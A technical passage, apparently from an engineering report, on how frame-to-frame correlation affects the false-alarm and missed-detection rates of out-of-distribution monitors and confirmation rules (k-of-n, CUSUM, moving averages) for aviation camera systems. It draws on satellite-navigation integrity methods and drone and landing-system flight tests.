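The true effective number also changes with the threshold, so a value estimated at one setting does not carry over to another.

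### The extremal index

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare high values, describes clustering with a number called the *extremal index*, θ. It is the inverse of the mean cluster size at very high thresholds. For a long record:

P(at least one flag) ≈ 1 − exp(−*n* × θ × *p*)

When the result is small, it is close to *n* × θ × *p*. With θ = 1, flags occur one at a time and the frames behave as if they were independent. With θ = 0.1, flags occur in groups of ten on average, and the permitted *p* is ten times higher than with θ = 1.

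This approach requires the score's statistics to stay the same over time and clusters to be short compared with the record, but the score need not be Gaussian or smooth. An analyst can estimate θ by choosing a high threshold, grouping the flagged frames into clusters and dividing the number of clusters by the number of flagged frames. The estimate depends on the threshold and on how many unflagged frames must separate two clusters. If it is still changing as the threshold rises, extrapolating is not safe.

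For the smooth Gaussian score it keeps changing over the whole useful range:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Share of frames flagged | Mean run length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5% | 24 frames |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 15 frames |
| 4.4 | 0.0006% | 11 frames |
| 5.0 | 0.00003% | 10 frames |

If an analyst measured the length of runs at the 5 percent threshold and assumed the same length at 4.4 standard deviations, they would predict fewer than half the alarms that occur.

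Runs of a Gaussian score above a threshold get shorter as the threshold rises, because the score tends to fall back towards its average by an amount proportional to its height, while the random scatter stays the same size. Two seconds after the score is at 2.0, its expected value is 1.2 with a scatter of 0.8, so it has about a 16 percent chance of being above 2.0. Two seconds after it is at 4.4, its expected value is 2.7 with the same scatter, so its chance of being above 4.4 is under 2 percent.

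Converting to alarms per hour requires the cluster size at the threshold in use. In theory θ equals 1 for this score, because runs shrink to single frames as the threshold rises. That would happen only at around 50 standard deviations, so the theoretical value is useless for setting a threshold at 4.4.

A heavy-tailed score, which produces very large values much more often than a bell curve would, may not behave this way. Suppose occasional shocks, such as a flash of glare, push the score up, after which it falls by 5 percent per frame, and the chance of exceeding a high level falls as the inverse square of that level. The shocks that cross a higher threshold are then proportionally larger, so the score takes just as long to fall back below it. The mean cluster size is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95²), or about 10 frames, at every high threshold.

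Long clusters reduce the number of alarms for a given *p*, but the heavy tail also makes a low *p* much harder to reach. With that tail, cutting the flag rate a thousandfold would require a threshold about 32 times higher. For a Gaussian score, raising the threshold from 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations cuts the flag rate by more than a thousandfold. Determining which kind of tail a detector has requires fitting the highest scores in the data, which raises the question of how large a sample is needed.

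### How satellite navigation makes the conversion

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which aircraft receivers already run, has this problem. It compares signals from more satellites than a position fix requires and raises an alert if they are inconsistent. The advanced version, ARAIM, uses several satellite systems and two frequencies.

The receiver typically produces one position estimate per second, but the requirements apply to an hour or an approach. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026), for example, defines integrity risk as the probability that, at some point during an operation, the receiver gives a position whose error exceeds the alert limit without warning the user within a permitted delay, the time-to-alert. Song, Milner and Macabiau (2024) explain in *Impact of Temporal Correlation of Errors on GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* that the number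 of effective samples links the probability at a single moment to the probability over an operation, and they estimate this number for ordinary RAIM.

Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, apply the same idea to alerts. They multiply the probability of an alert at one moment by the effective number of samples, and require the result to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. The full calculation sums over the fault-free case and the possible satellite faults, and includes alerts that the receiver could not resolve by excluding a satellite.

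She, Misovec and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, give settings that six research groups used to check their software against each other. For a one-hour exposure, these include 450 effective samples and a horizontal false-alert allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per sample. For a single two-sided Gaussian test, dividing the allowance among 450 samples raises the threshold from about 5.0 to 6.1 standard deviations.

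The figure of 450 matches an upper bound that Blanch and colleagues derived for undetected errors. Such an error counts against the receiver only if it lasts through the time-to-alert. If samples are spaced by the time-to-alert, any error that long must cover at least one of them, so checking the samples is enough. The bound is 360 to 450 samples per hour, or 25 for a 150-second approach with a 6-second time-to-alert.

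The grid argument does not cover false alerts, because they need no minimum duration, and Blanch and colleagues note that the number for alerts may differ from the one for undetected errors. Using the same method for the landing aid's false alarms would set *p* too high. A 6-second grid has 30 points in a 3-minute approach, which would permit a *p* of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. At that *p*, with the smooth score and a monitor that reacts to any flagged frame, Rice's formula gives 5 × 10⁻³ alarms per approach, five times the budget.

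Estimates of the effective number of samples vary widely even within satellite navigation. Mimouni, Maliet and Antic (2023), in *A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs*, describe an aviation standard that treats position errors as perfectly correlated within 360 seconds and independent beyond that. This period, which comes from the time scale of ionospheric corrections, gives 10 samples per hour and one for a 150-second approach. A case study in *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* arrived at more than 1,700 effective samples and found that some operations would no longer reach 99.5 percent availability.

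An older version of the ARAIM reference algorithm also assumed strong correlation over time. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup's *Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019) applied an international limit of 8 × 10⁻⁶ interruptions per 15 seconds to a full 150 seconds, on the grounds that the errors hardly change in that time. Treating the ten 15-second periods as independent would have made the limit for the approach ten times higher.

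Mimouni and colleagues propose avoiding the question by assuming independence. They show that the chance of at least one Gaussian error exceeding a limit in either direction is highest when the errors are independent. They apply this to the bounds a receiver places on its position error, not to false alerts. For a risk of 10⁻⁷, the bound widens from 5.33 standard deviations with one sample to 5.88 with 25 independent samples, or about 10 percent. For the landing aid's smooth score, replacing Rice's formula with the union bound raises the threshold by a similar proportion, from 4.4 to 4.9.

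A small change in threshold can still make a weak detector miss substantially more OOD frames. In the bell-curve example, the share missed rises from 86 to 94 percent. The effect may be modest for satellite receivers that have margin to spare. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* reports a loss of worldwide availability of up to about 1 percent after accounting for effective samples.

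Modeling the correlation in more detail can also loosen the bound. Mimouni and colleagues tested an earlier method that finds a Gauss–Markov process at least as strong as the real errors at every frequency. For errors with a 360-second time constant, the method gave a bound of 5.80 standard deviations. When they made just 5 percent of the variance fast, uncorrelated noise, the bound rose to 9.86, far more than complete independence would require.

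Simulation is the alternative to a formula. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) simulates many random sequences to compute each sample's false-alert probability conditional on the samples before it, because the equations are hard to solve directly. Conditional and unconditional probabilities can differ greatly. In the smooth landing example, the detector flags any given frame with probability 6.1 × 10⁻⁶, but the chance that a frame raises the first alarm of the approach averages only 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, because most flagged frames continue a run of flagged frames.

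*Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) describes tests in a draft standard that count events in simulated time. Each trial lasts one hour, and the receiver fails it if at any moment the position error exceeds its stated bound without being detected. A failure counts once, however long it lasts. The noise is a Gauss–Markov process with a 4-second time constant, which the researchers chose because it is close to the worst case. This noise gives many effectively independent exposures in an hour, but changes too slowly for the receiver to average it away before the time-to-alert expires.

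### What changes with a camera

A camera monitor's designers can use some of this method directly. They can define the event over a whole approach, choose the per-frame probability to fit, and test the result by counting alarms on complete sequences instead of classifying single images. The test in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* uses the RAIM check with runway points in the image in place of satellite distances. It checks one image at a time, so its false alarm rate would need the same conversion.

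The draft ARAIM standard fully specifies the error model for its tests, so simulation can determine the false alarm rate. That model does not carry over to OOD scores, and there is no agreed model of how an OOD score varies over an approach. The landing paper's check uses the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, which the paper warns can be trusted only on data where the network generalises well. A false alarm probability calculated from those estimates is therefore valid only for conditions like those in which developers checked them.

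Camera scores also depend on the airport, the light and the weather, which may not change at all during a 3-minute approach. When they stay constant, they raise or lower the score for the whole approach, unlike fluctuations that last only seconds. Measuring the correlation time within one approach will not reveal this shift.

Suppose the designers set the smooth score's threshold at 4.4 standard deviations above its average, using recordings without low sun, and the monitor meets its budget of 10⁻³ false alarms per approach in those conditions. Suppose also that low sun occurs on one approach in a hundred and raises the whole score by two standard deviations without affecting the network's output. The threshold is then only 2.4 standard deviations above the new average, and more than half of the low-sun approaches have a false alarm. The rate across all approaches is about six times the budget,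 and low-sun approaches produce more than four-fifths of the false alarms.

Pooling the data before calculating gives a different wrong answer. The detector flags 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ of all frames, and multiplying this by the 165 effective samples from the smooth example gives a predicted 1.5 × 10⁻² alarms per approach, more than twice the true rate. The flags on sunny approaches come in longer and more numerous runs than assumed in the formula, so they affect fewer approaches.

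Analysts can avoid both errors by weighting a separate probability for each condition, as with the test counts in the previous section:

P(alarm per approach) = Σ (share of approaches in condition *c*) × P(alarm | *c*)

Rice's formula or an extremal index may be reasonable within one condition, where the score's statistics are fairly steady, but neither is suitable for the mixture of conditions. For the landing aid, the harmless glare encounters will probably account for most of the sum, as they did when the designers set the budget. Exactly how frame-to-frame correlation is treated on clear days would then matter much less.

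The last step is to divide the false-alarm probability per approach by the flight time. With one approach every two flight hours, a probability of 10⁻³ per approach is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. If the aid runs for three minutes per approach, the same probability is 0.02 per hour of the aid's operation.

### Flagged frames in the DLR flight tests

Torens and colleagues' drone flights at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in October 2022 provide a small example from real video. The drone carried a camera and a network for detecting people on a landing site. Mannequins stood in for the people. One monitor checked altitude, speed, camera angle and position against the conditions the network was designed for. Another checked for OOD images using the same four image properties as the detector in the runway study.

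The researchers recorded 6,993 images on twelve flights. Before the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred or faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the amount of edges fell sharply. The highest edge value on the taped flight was 0.01, and the lowest among the comparison images was 0.1.

Any threshold between those values would flag every image on the taped flight and none of the comparison images. If the flights had produced equal numbers of images, the detector would have flagged one image in twelve, in a single run of about 580 images. That run would count as one alarm in twelve flights, the lower limit of the range that holds under any dependence between images. An analyst who treated the images as independent would instead expect flags on practically every flight.

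The other monitor would also have flagged whole flights. The network was designed for altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. Six of the twelve flights were deliberately flown outside at least one of these limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

Many of those flags would have been useful. The network found 51 percent of the mannequins in 587 hand-labelled images, but 87 percent in the images within the design conditions. The share of its detections that were correct also rose, from 74 to 96 percent.

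These tests are weak evidence about natural false alarms, because the researchers chose the tape, the altitudes and the camera angles, and kept most of them fixed for a whole flight. Torens and colleagues do not report run lengths or an hourly alarm rate. Still, dirt on a lens would probably stay in place like the tape until someone cleaned it. An airplane with a dirty lens could raise an alarm on every approach for days, so alarms on separate flights would not be independent either.

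The researchers propose giving the pilot a warning light for each filtered image, a running total, and a count of the images filtered in the last 30 seconds. On the taped flight, the 30-second count would have risen until it included every image from that period, and stayed there. An isolated flag would have raised the count by one for 30 seconds.

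## Confirming an alarm over several frames

So far we have assumed that the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the detector flags one frame. Designers usually add *confirmation logic*, a rule that raises an alarm only after the detector has flagged enough frames in a window. The rule can remove false alarms, but it also delays true ones, and an alarm that comes too late counts as a missed detection. How many false alarms it removes depends mostly on whether the detector tends to wrongly flag neighbouring frames together.

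### Flags in a row and flags in a window

The simplest rule is *persistence*. The monitor raises an alarm after *m* flagged frames in a row, and a single unflagged frame resets the count. At 10 frames per second, a rule of five in a row takes at least half a second. If the detector flags each frame of a dangerous error with probability *r*, independently of the others, the average wait is:

mean delay in frames = (*r*⁻ᵐ − 1) ÷ (1 − *r*)

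Balduzzi and colleagues use this formula to estimate how long their landing system takes to lock onto a runway that has come into view. If the system requires five detections in a row and has a recall of 95 percent, the mean delay is 5.8 frames. The delay grows quickly as recall falls, because every missed frame restarts the count. The bell-curve detector from earlier has a recall of 58 percent when it flags one ordinary frame in 1,000. At that recall, five flags in a row would take 34 frames on average, or 3.4 seconds.

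A *k-of-n* rule raises an alarm when the detector has flagged at least *k* of the last *n* frames, even if the flagged frames are not consecutive. Suppose a dangerous error lasts five frames and recall is 95 percent, again with independent frames. A rule requiring five flags in a row misses 23 percent of such errors, three in a row misses 5.7 percent, and three of five misses 0.12 percent. However, scattered false flags can also add up to an alarm under a *k-of-n* rule.

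For false alarms, take a detector that flags 5 percent of ordinary frames. If the frames are independent, the probability that a window of five contains at least three flags is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 1.2 × 10⁻³

Suppose a detector wrongly flags each frame with probability 0.05. If the frames are independent, three flags in a row have a probability of 0.05³ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. If a flagged frame is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04, more than 300 times higher. A filter that requires at least three flags in five frames has the same problem. It cuts the false alarm probability by a factor of more than 40 if the frames are independent, but if all five frames always get the same result, the probability is still 0.05.

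These are probabilities for one window, and an approach contains almost 1,800 overlapping windows. As with runs of flagged frames, an analyst has to count the moments when the rule is newly met. For a *k*-of-*n* rule, this happens when a flagged frame enters the window, an unflagged one leaves, and the *n* − 1 frames between them contain exactly *k* − 1 flags. With independent frames and a flag rate of *p*:

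alarm starts per frame = C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

Here C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to place *k* − 1 flags among *n* − 1 frames. The table applies the formula to a whole approach and compares the result with the case where a flagged frame has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another flagged frame. The detector flags 5 percent of frames in both cases.

| Rule | Alarm starts per approach, independent frames | Alarm starts per approach, 0.9 chance of another flag |
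|---|---|---|
| Any flagged frame | 86 | 9.0 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 in a row | 0.21 | 7.3 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.009 | 5.2 |
| 5 in a row | 0.0005 | 5.9 |

If frames are independent, requiring five flagged frames in a row is enough to meet the budget of 10⁻³ false alarms per approach. If a flagged frame has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the same rule produces about 5,900 times as many false alarms as the budget allows. Each extra frame required removes only a tenth of the remaining false alarms, so meeting the budget takes 88 flagged frames in a row.

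Waiting 8.8 seconds to confirm an alarm would be dangerous. If dangerous errors are equally likely to begin at any point in the 180-second approach, about 5 percent begin too late for the monitor to confirm them before the approach ends. With 10⁻³ dangerous errors per approach, that is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ unconfirmed errors per approach, nearly 500 times the allowance for undetected misleading guidance. Some of these errors would begin too close to touchdown to move the airplane far, but to meet the allowance, the designers would have to show that this is true of almost all of them.

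In practice, flags may also last longer than a constant probability of 0.9 implies. If harmless glare keeps the score high for the whole approach, no window shorter than the approach will remove the alarm.

### Tracking a runway from frame to frame

The second joint report by EASA and Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), discusses why some errors persist. It examines a camera system that detects other aircraft. The work dates from 2020 and 2021.

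In their design, the neural network processes one image at a time, and conventional software called a tracker links its detections over time. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the tracker does not show to the pilot. Further detections can turn it into a confirmed track. If the network then misses the aircraft in a few frames, the tracker extrapolates the aircraft's position. It deletes the track if no more detections arrive.

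Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors from sustained ones. An isolated error comes from a quirk in the network's response to one image, and changing a single pixel might correct it. The next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong, so confirmation logic works well on these errors. A sustained error occurs where the training data are sparse or the task is intrinsically harder, so one bad frame makes the next more likely to be bad too. For sustained errors, Cima and colleagues recommend measuring the network's performance separately in different parts of its operating conditions, because an overall average can hide poor performance in some of them.

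This is a particular problem for OOD detection because an OOD detector is meant to flag inputs that are poorly represented in the training data. Its flags are therefore likely to persist across frames, whether or not the network's output is wrong.

The landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues tested shows how much the independence assumption can matter. The system drops its lock on the runway after a set number of missed frames in a row. They assumed that the network misses the runway in 10 percent of frames, independently, and calculated the chance of losing the lock during 5 minutes at 6 frames per second (1,800 frames). That chance was 0.016 if the system tolerated up to four misses in a row, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it tolerated nine. With the same overall miss rate, but a 0.9 probability that each miss is followed by another, the expected number of lost locks would be about 12 if the system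 tolerated four misses and about 7 if it tolerated nine.

They describe their calculation as an illustration and say that a complete assessment would include correlations. They also measured correlation in a second network, which estimates the runway's geometry after the system has found it. Its errors had correlation times of about 3 seconds, or 18 frames. This makes it hard to defend the assumption that missed runways are independent from frame to frame, although it doesn't give the correlation time for those misses.

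Most false detections in flight also lasted for several frames. Balduzzi and colleagues give a bound that applies if false detections occur at random places in the image. If the network made one in 5 percent of frames, the probability that five in a row would fall in the same hundredth of the image is at most (0.01 × 0.05)⁵, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. But during the flight tests, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. Requiring several detections did not help because the river looked like a runway in every frame.

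Cima and colleagues also consider how far a safety case can rely on an OOD monitor. They treat the monitor as a statistical test that can raise false alarms and miss OOD data, and ask for a careful estimate of the probability of a miss. They criticise designs that accept an unassured network because it has a monitor. Recognising a dangerous situation may be as difficult as the original task, and even a perfect monitor would not make the network perform that task correctly. They therefore want a high assurance level for the network, the tracker and the OOD monitor together.

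The landing aid's alarm rate therefore depends on how the detector's flags are distributed in flight, even if engineers prove that the confirmation logic counts to five correctly. The public version of the report gives no figures for this because Daedalean kept its detailed analysis of the tracker confidential.

### Averages and cumulative sums

Counting flags discards information, since a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. With a *moving average*, the monitor instead averages the last *n* scores and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. A longer window reduces random scatter but makes the monitor respond more slowly.

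If frames are independent, averaging five scores divides their scatter by √5, or about 2.2. For the bell-curve detector, the centres of the ordinary and OOD curves are then 7.4 standard deviations apart instead of 3.29, which exceeds the 6.8 needed to flag only one ordinary frame in 1,000 and miss only one OOD frame in 10,000. With the smooth score from the previous section, whose correlation time is 2 seconds, five neighbouring scores are nearly identical, so averaging them reduces the scatter by only about 0.25 percent. Reaching a separation of 6.8 standard deviations would require averaging over about 20 seconds, and after an error began, the average would typically take 9 seconds to cross the threshold.

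An *exponential moving average* doesn't require storing a window of past scores. Each new average is α times the latest score plus 1 − α times the previous average. With α = 0.3, the average reflects half of a sudden change after two steps and 90 percent after seven. A smaller α gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared two ways of smoothing simulated errors in their system's position estimates. A 2-second moving average left some outliers on a curved approach, but a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction of how the aircraft is moving, removed them. The simulation treated errors in successive frames as independent, so it probably overstates how much either filter would help in flight.

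The *cumulative sum test* (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, looks for a sustained rise in the score without fixing a window length. At each frame the monitor updates a running sum *S*:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + score − *k*)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is usually halfway between the average score on ordinary frames and the average expected during an error. For the bell-curve detector, with scores measured in standard deviations from the ordinary average, *k* is about 1.6. If five scores in a row are 0.2, 2.5, 3.4, 1.0 and 4.0, the sum after each score is 0, 0.9, 2.7, 2.1 and 4.5. The low fourth score reduces the sum only slightly, whereas under a persistence rule it would reset the count to zero.

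Engineers usually choose *h* from the mean time between false alarms, which is already in hours. One false alarm per 1,000 approaches is one per 50 hours of the aid's operation (1.8 million frames), or one per 2,000 flight hours. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and *k* is halfway between the two averages, the mean number of frames between false alarms is at least exp(Δ × *h*), where Δ is the rise in the average score during an error. With Δ = 3.29, an *h* of 4.4 is enough to reach 1.8 million frames. The sum rises by about 1.6 per frame during an error, so the alarm takes about three frames. A higher *h* makes false alarms rarer but delays the alarm, so more short errors end before it.

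This result also fails when scores are correlated from frame to frame. With the 2-second smooth score, ordinary frames produce long stretches of high scores, and the sum fluctuates about seven times as widely. Keeping the same mean time between false alarms would increase the delay from three frames to roughly 10 seconds.

CUSUM is also sensitive to small differences that persist. In the earlier example, low sun raises all the scores by two standard deviations on one approach in a hundred without affecting the network's output. That is more than the allowance of 1.6, so the sum keeps climbing and passes the alarm threshold of 4.4 after about 12 frames. Nearly every low-sun approach would then have a false alarm, and these alone would be ten times the budget.

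### A smoothed score and CUSUM on damaged drones

*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (Khushiyant, 2026) found a similar problem in motion-sensor recordings from 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone. Six flights had undamaged propellers, six had a blade with 5 percent damage, and six had a blade with 10 percent damage. The main detector divided each recording into overlapping 1.3-second windows and scored how much better a model of damaged flight explained each window than a model of healthy flight did. It then smoothed the scores with an exponential moving average (α = 0.3). The study tested each flight with models fitted to the other 17.

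The study compares false alarm rates at thresholds that give the same detection rate:

| Damaged windows detected | Healthy windows flagged, smoothed score | Healthy windows flagged, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 46.0% | 72.1% |
| 95% | 69.4% | 85.0% |

The smoothed score did better than the CUSUM baseline at every detection rate, but smoothing may not be the main reason. The detector that produced the score was trained on damaged flights, while the baseline measured only how far a window was from healthy flight. Smoothing alone raised the main detector's AUROC only from 0.837 to 0.862.

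Neither method is close to meeting an aviation budget. A new window begins about every 0.66 seconds, so flagging 20.4 percent of healthy windows produces about 1,100 flags per hour of healthy flight. Khushiyant considers that rate acceptable for a monitor that prompts further checks. The paper reports detecting 93 percent of the larger damage and 81 percent of the smaller at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

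Khushiyant then tested rules for classifying whole flights. One rule flagged a flight as faulty if more than half of its smoothed scores were above zero. It identified all 12 damaged flights and wrongly flagged one of the six healthy ones. Because the rule needs scores from the whole flight, it is useful for maintenance but too late to help with a landing.

The running CUSUM also detected all 12 damaged flights, but it eventually raised an alarm on all six healthy flights. Khushiyant concludes that cumulative methods need a way to reset. Resetting would not help for long if the healthy flights differed from the training flights, as low-sun approaches do, because the sum would start climbing again.

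The average CUSUM delay was 15.8 windows, reported as about 21 seconds. Since the windows overlap by half, the elapsed time would be closer to 11 seconds. Neither figure shows how quickly the method would detect a blade breaking in flight, because the damage was already present at takeoff.

### Six detections in twelve images

A designer can also work backwards from a safety target to a *k*-of-*n* rule. Pai does this for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The system comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai keeps that paper's numerical targets but corrects its fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing even when all the equipment works, if the network does not recognise the sign.

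The calculation starts from a minor failure condition, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ per flight for the assumed 4-hour flight. The fault tree allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the network misses. Dividing by the average of two signs per flight gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation, but after the division it makes more sense as a limit per sign.

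The window length depends on how quickly the airplane has to stop. It taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. In the 3 seconds that the pilot needs to react, the airplane covers 46 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Pai uses a window of 12 images, which fits in that time at about 10 images per second.

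The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network fails on each image independently with probability *q*:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *qⁱ* × (1 − *q*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

This probability equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *q* is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the probability to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. Requiring only five detections would allow the network to miss about 17 percent of images, and requiring seven would allow it to miss only about 8 percent.

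Dmitriev and colleagues had required five detections and allowed a per-image miss probability of 0.19, using a different approximation. By Pai's formula, a system with those values would miss 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the target.

Pai also sets a *tolerable miss ratio*, the share of images in a window that the network may miss. At a per-image miss probability of 0.1, a window of 12 images has an average of 1.2 misses, with a standard deviation of 1.04. Adding the two and dividing by 12 gives a ratio of 0.187. This can't sensibly be a limit on every window, because a network that exactly meets the 0.1 requirement would exceed it in 11 percent of windows by missing three or more images. Three misses still leave nine detections, which are easily enough to confirm the sign.

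All these per-image numbers assume that successive images are independent, which they are not. Pai calls for realistic tests, and also argues that random failure lies between perfect performance and consistent failure, and that the requirements meet the target by construction. That argument is not enough. Suppose one sign in a hundred is so weathered that the network misses it in 90 percent of images, and the network misses other signs in 9.2 percent of images. Its average miss probability is 0.1, so it meets the per-image requirement. But the system fails to confirm nearly every weathered sign, so it misses about 1 percent of all signs, which is 50 times the target. If the network instead missed 10 percent of signs in every image and the rest in none, the system's miss rate would be 500 times the target.

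Both networks would fail Pai's requirement for whole signs in tests on realistic sequences. The per-image requirement is still useful during development, because a network that fails it is unlikely to be good enough.

The derivation also leaves out false confirmations because it assumes that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. Pai says that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false detections. Based on the 6-of-12 row in the table above, 3 minutes of taxiing at 10 images per second with a 5 percent false detection rate would produce 0.009 false confirmations if images were independent, but 5.2 if each false detection had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another.

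### Choosing the window and threshold

The designers of the landing aid can avoid the independence assumption by testing each rule on complete recorded approaches. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Work out the time available.** Suppose simulator tests show that dangerous guidance takes at least 5 seconds to bring the airplane too far off course, and that pilots need 3 seconds to respond to an alarm. The monitor then has 2 seconds, or 20 frames, including any processing delay. The time may be shorter near the ground, so the designers should use the worst point at which they still rely on the monitor.
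2. **Record whole approaches.** The recordings need every frame's score in its original order, the condition (such as low sun), and the moment when any dangerous error began and ended.
3. **Replay the scores through each rule.** The replay should include what the monitor does after an alarm, such as withdrawing the guidance for the rest of the approach.
4. **Count approaches and errors instead of windows.** An alarm more than 20 frames after a dangerous error began is a miss.
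5. **Weight the results by condition.** As with the earlier test counts, the designers combine the rates for each condition in the proportions expected in service.

The result might look like this for 10,000 approaches with safe output throughout and 200 with a dangerous error. The numbers are invented and already weighted for service:

| Rule | False alarms in 10,000 approaches | Errors caught in time | Caught late | Never caught |
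|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged frame | 60 | 186 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 in a row | 31 | 180 | 6 | 14 |
| 8 of 12 | 22 | 183 | 5 | 12 |
| 40 of 60 | 8 | 0 | 182 | 18 |
| 8 of 12, higher threshold | 9 | 131 | 17 | 52 |

The 40-of-60 rule meets the budget of 10 false alarms, but it takes at least 4 seconds to raise an alarm, so every alarm is late. Raising the threshold for the 8-of-12 rule also meets the budget, but then the monitor misses about a third of the dangerous errors. None of these rules is acceptable, and trying more windows and thresholds is unlikely to find one that is. The designers need a detector that better separates harmless conditions from dangerous ones, or a second check that does not share the current detector's weaknesses.

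Designers can test how much of a filter's apparent benefit depends on independence between frames by shuffling the frames within each approach and replaying them. If requiring five flagged frames in a row removes nearly all the false alarms from the shuffled recordings but only half from the originals, the false flags come in long runs, and a slightly longer window will not help much.

Once the designers have chosen a rule, they should test it without changing it on new approaches, preferably at airports they did not use when choosing. They should also put all recordings from consecutive flights of the same airplane in either the selection set or the test set, because the same dirty lens could otherwise appear in both.

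## Estimating missed detections per encounter and per hour

In glare, the landing aid's monitor is allowed to miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000. Per-frame recall cannot show whether a monitor meets that limit, because the danger comes from an error that passes without an alarm in any frame. An analyst has to estimate the chance of such a miss in each condition that causes errors, then weight that chance by how often the condition occurs.

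### From missed frames to a missed error

A missed detection occurs when a dangerous error lasts for the full time available to act, 20 frames in the earlier example, without the monitor raising an alarm. An alarm raised before the error began counts as a detection, because the monitor had already withdrawn the guidance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework for robots in which designers similarly give every monitored condition a required response and a deadline for it.

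Suppose the detector flags 95 percent of the frames on which the network is dangerously wrong, and one flag is enough for an alarm. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, which is a billion times lower than the target. But the detector could also reach 95 percent by flagging every frame of most errors and no frame of the rest, in which case it would miss 5 percent of errors no matter how many frames it saw.

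| How missed frames are related | Chance of missing all 10 frames | Chance of missing all 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| After a missed frame, a 0.9 chance of missing the next | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Same result on every frame of an error | 5% | 5% |

A real detector is probably blind to a few errors and catches most frames of the others. If *b* is the share of errors to which it is blind, and *q* is its miss rate per frame on the others, then over *n* frames:

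P(error missed) = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*ⁿ

With *b* at 1 percent and *q* at 4 percent, per-frame recall is again 95 percent. After ten frames the second term is negligible, but the 1 percent from *b* remains, which is 100 times the target. A faster camera would not reduce it, and a *k*-of-*n* rule could only increase it.

Counting whole runs avoids the problem. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor on 100 difficult runs. In 31 of them, a perception network failed its safety requirement without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The paper attributes the other two to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but they still count as misses in a hazard rate, and extra frames would not have prevented them.

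Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated how many missed frames it takes to cause a crash. In their example, a self-driving car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using PointPillars, a network that finds objects in laser scans, at 10 frames per second. The car's tracking software loses the stopped car after nine missed frames in a row. In the worst case, interrupting the braking for another 0.48 seconds, or five frames, leads to a collision. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. If the network misses each frame independently with probability *p*:

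P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 14 to 55

Salay and colleagues call this a *linking expression*. They measured *p* on street scenes from Karlsruhe, with crowded scenes (more than 10 objects within 40 metres) counted separately, and used the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval:

| Scenes | Frames tested | Frames missed | Upper bound on *p* | Chance of 14 or more misses |
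|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

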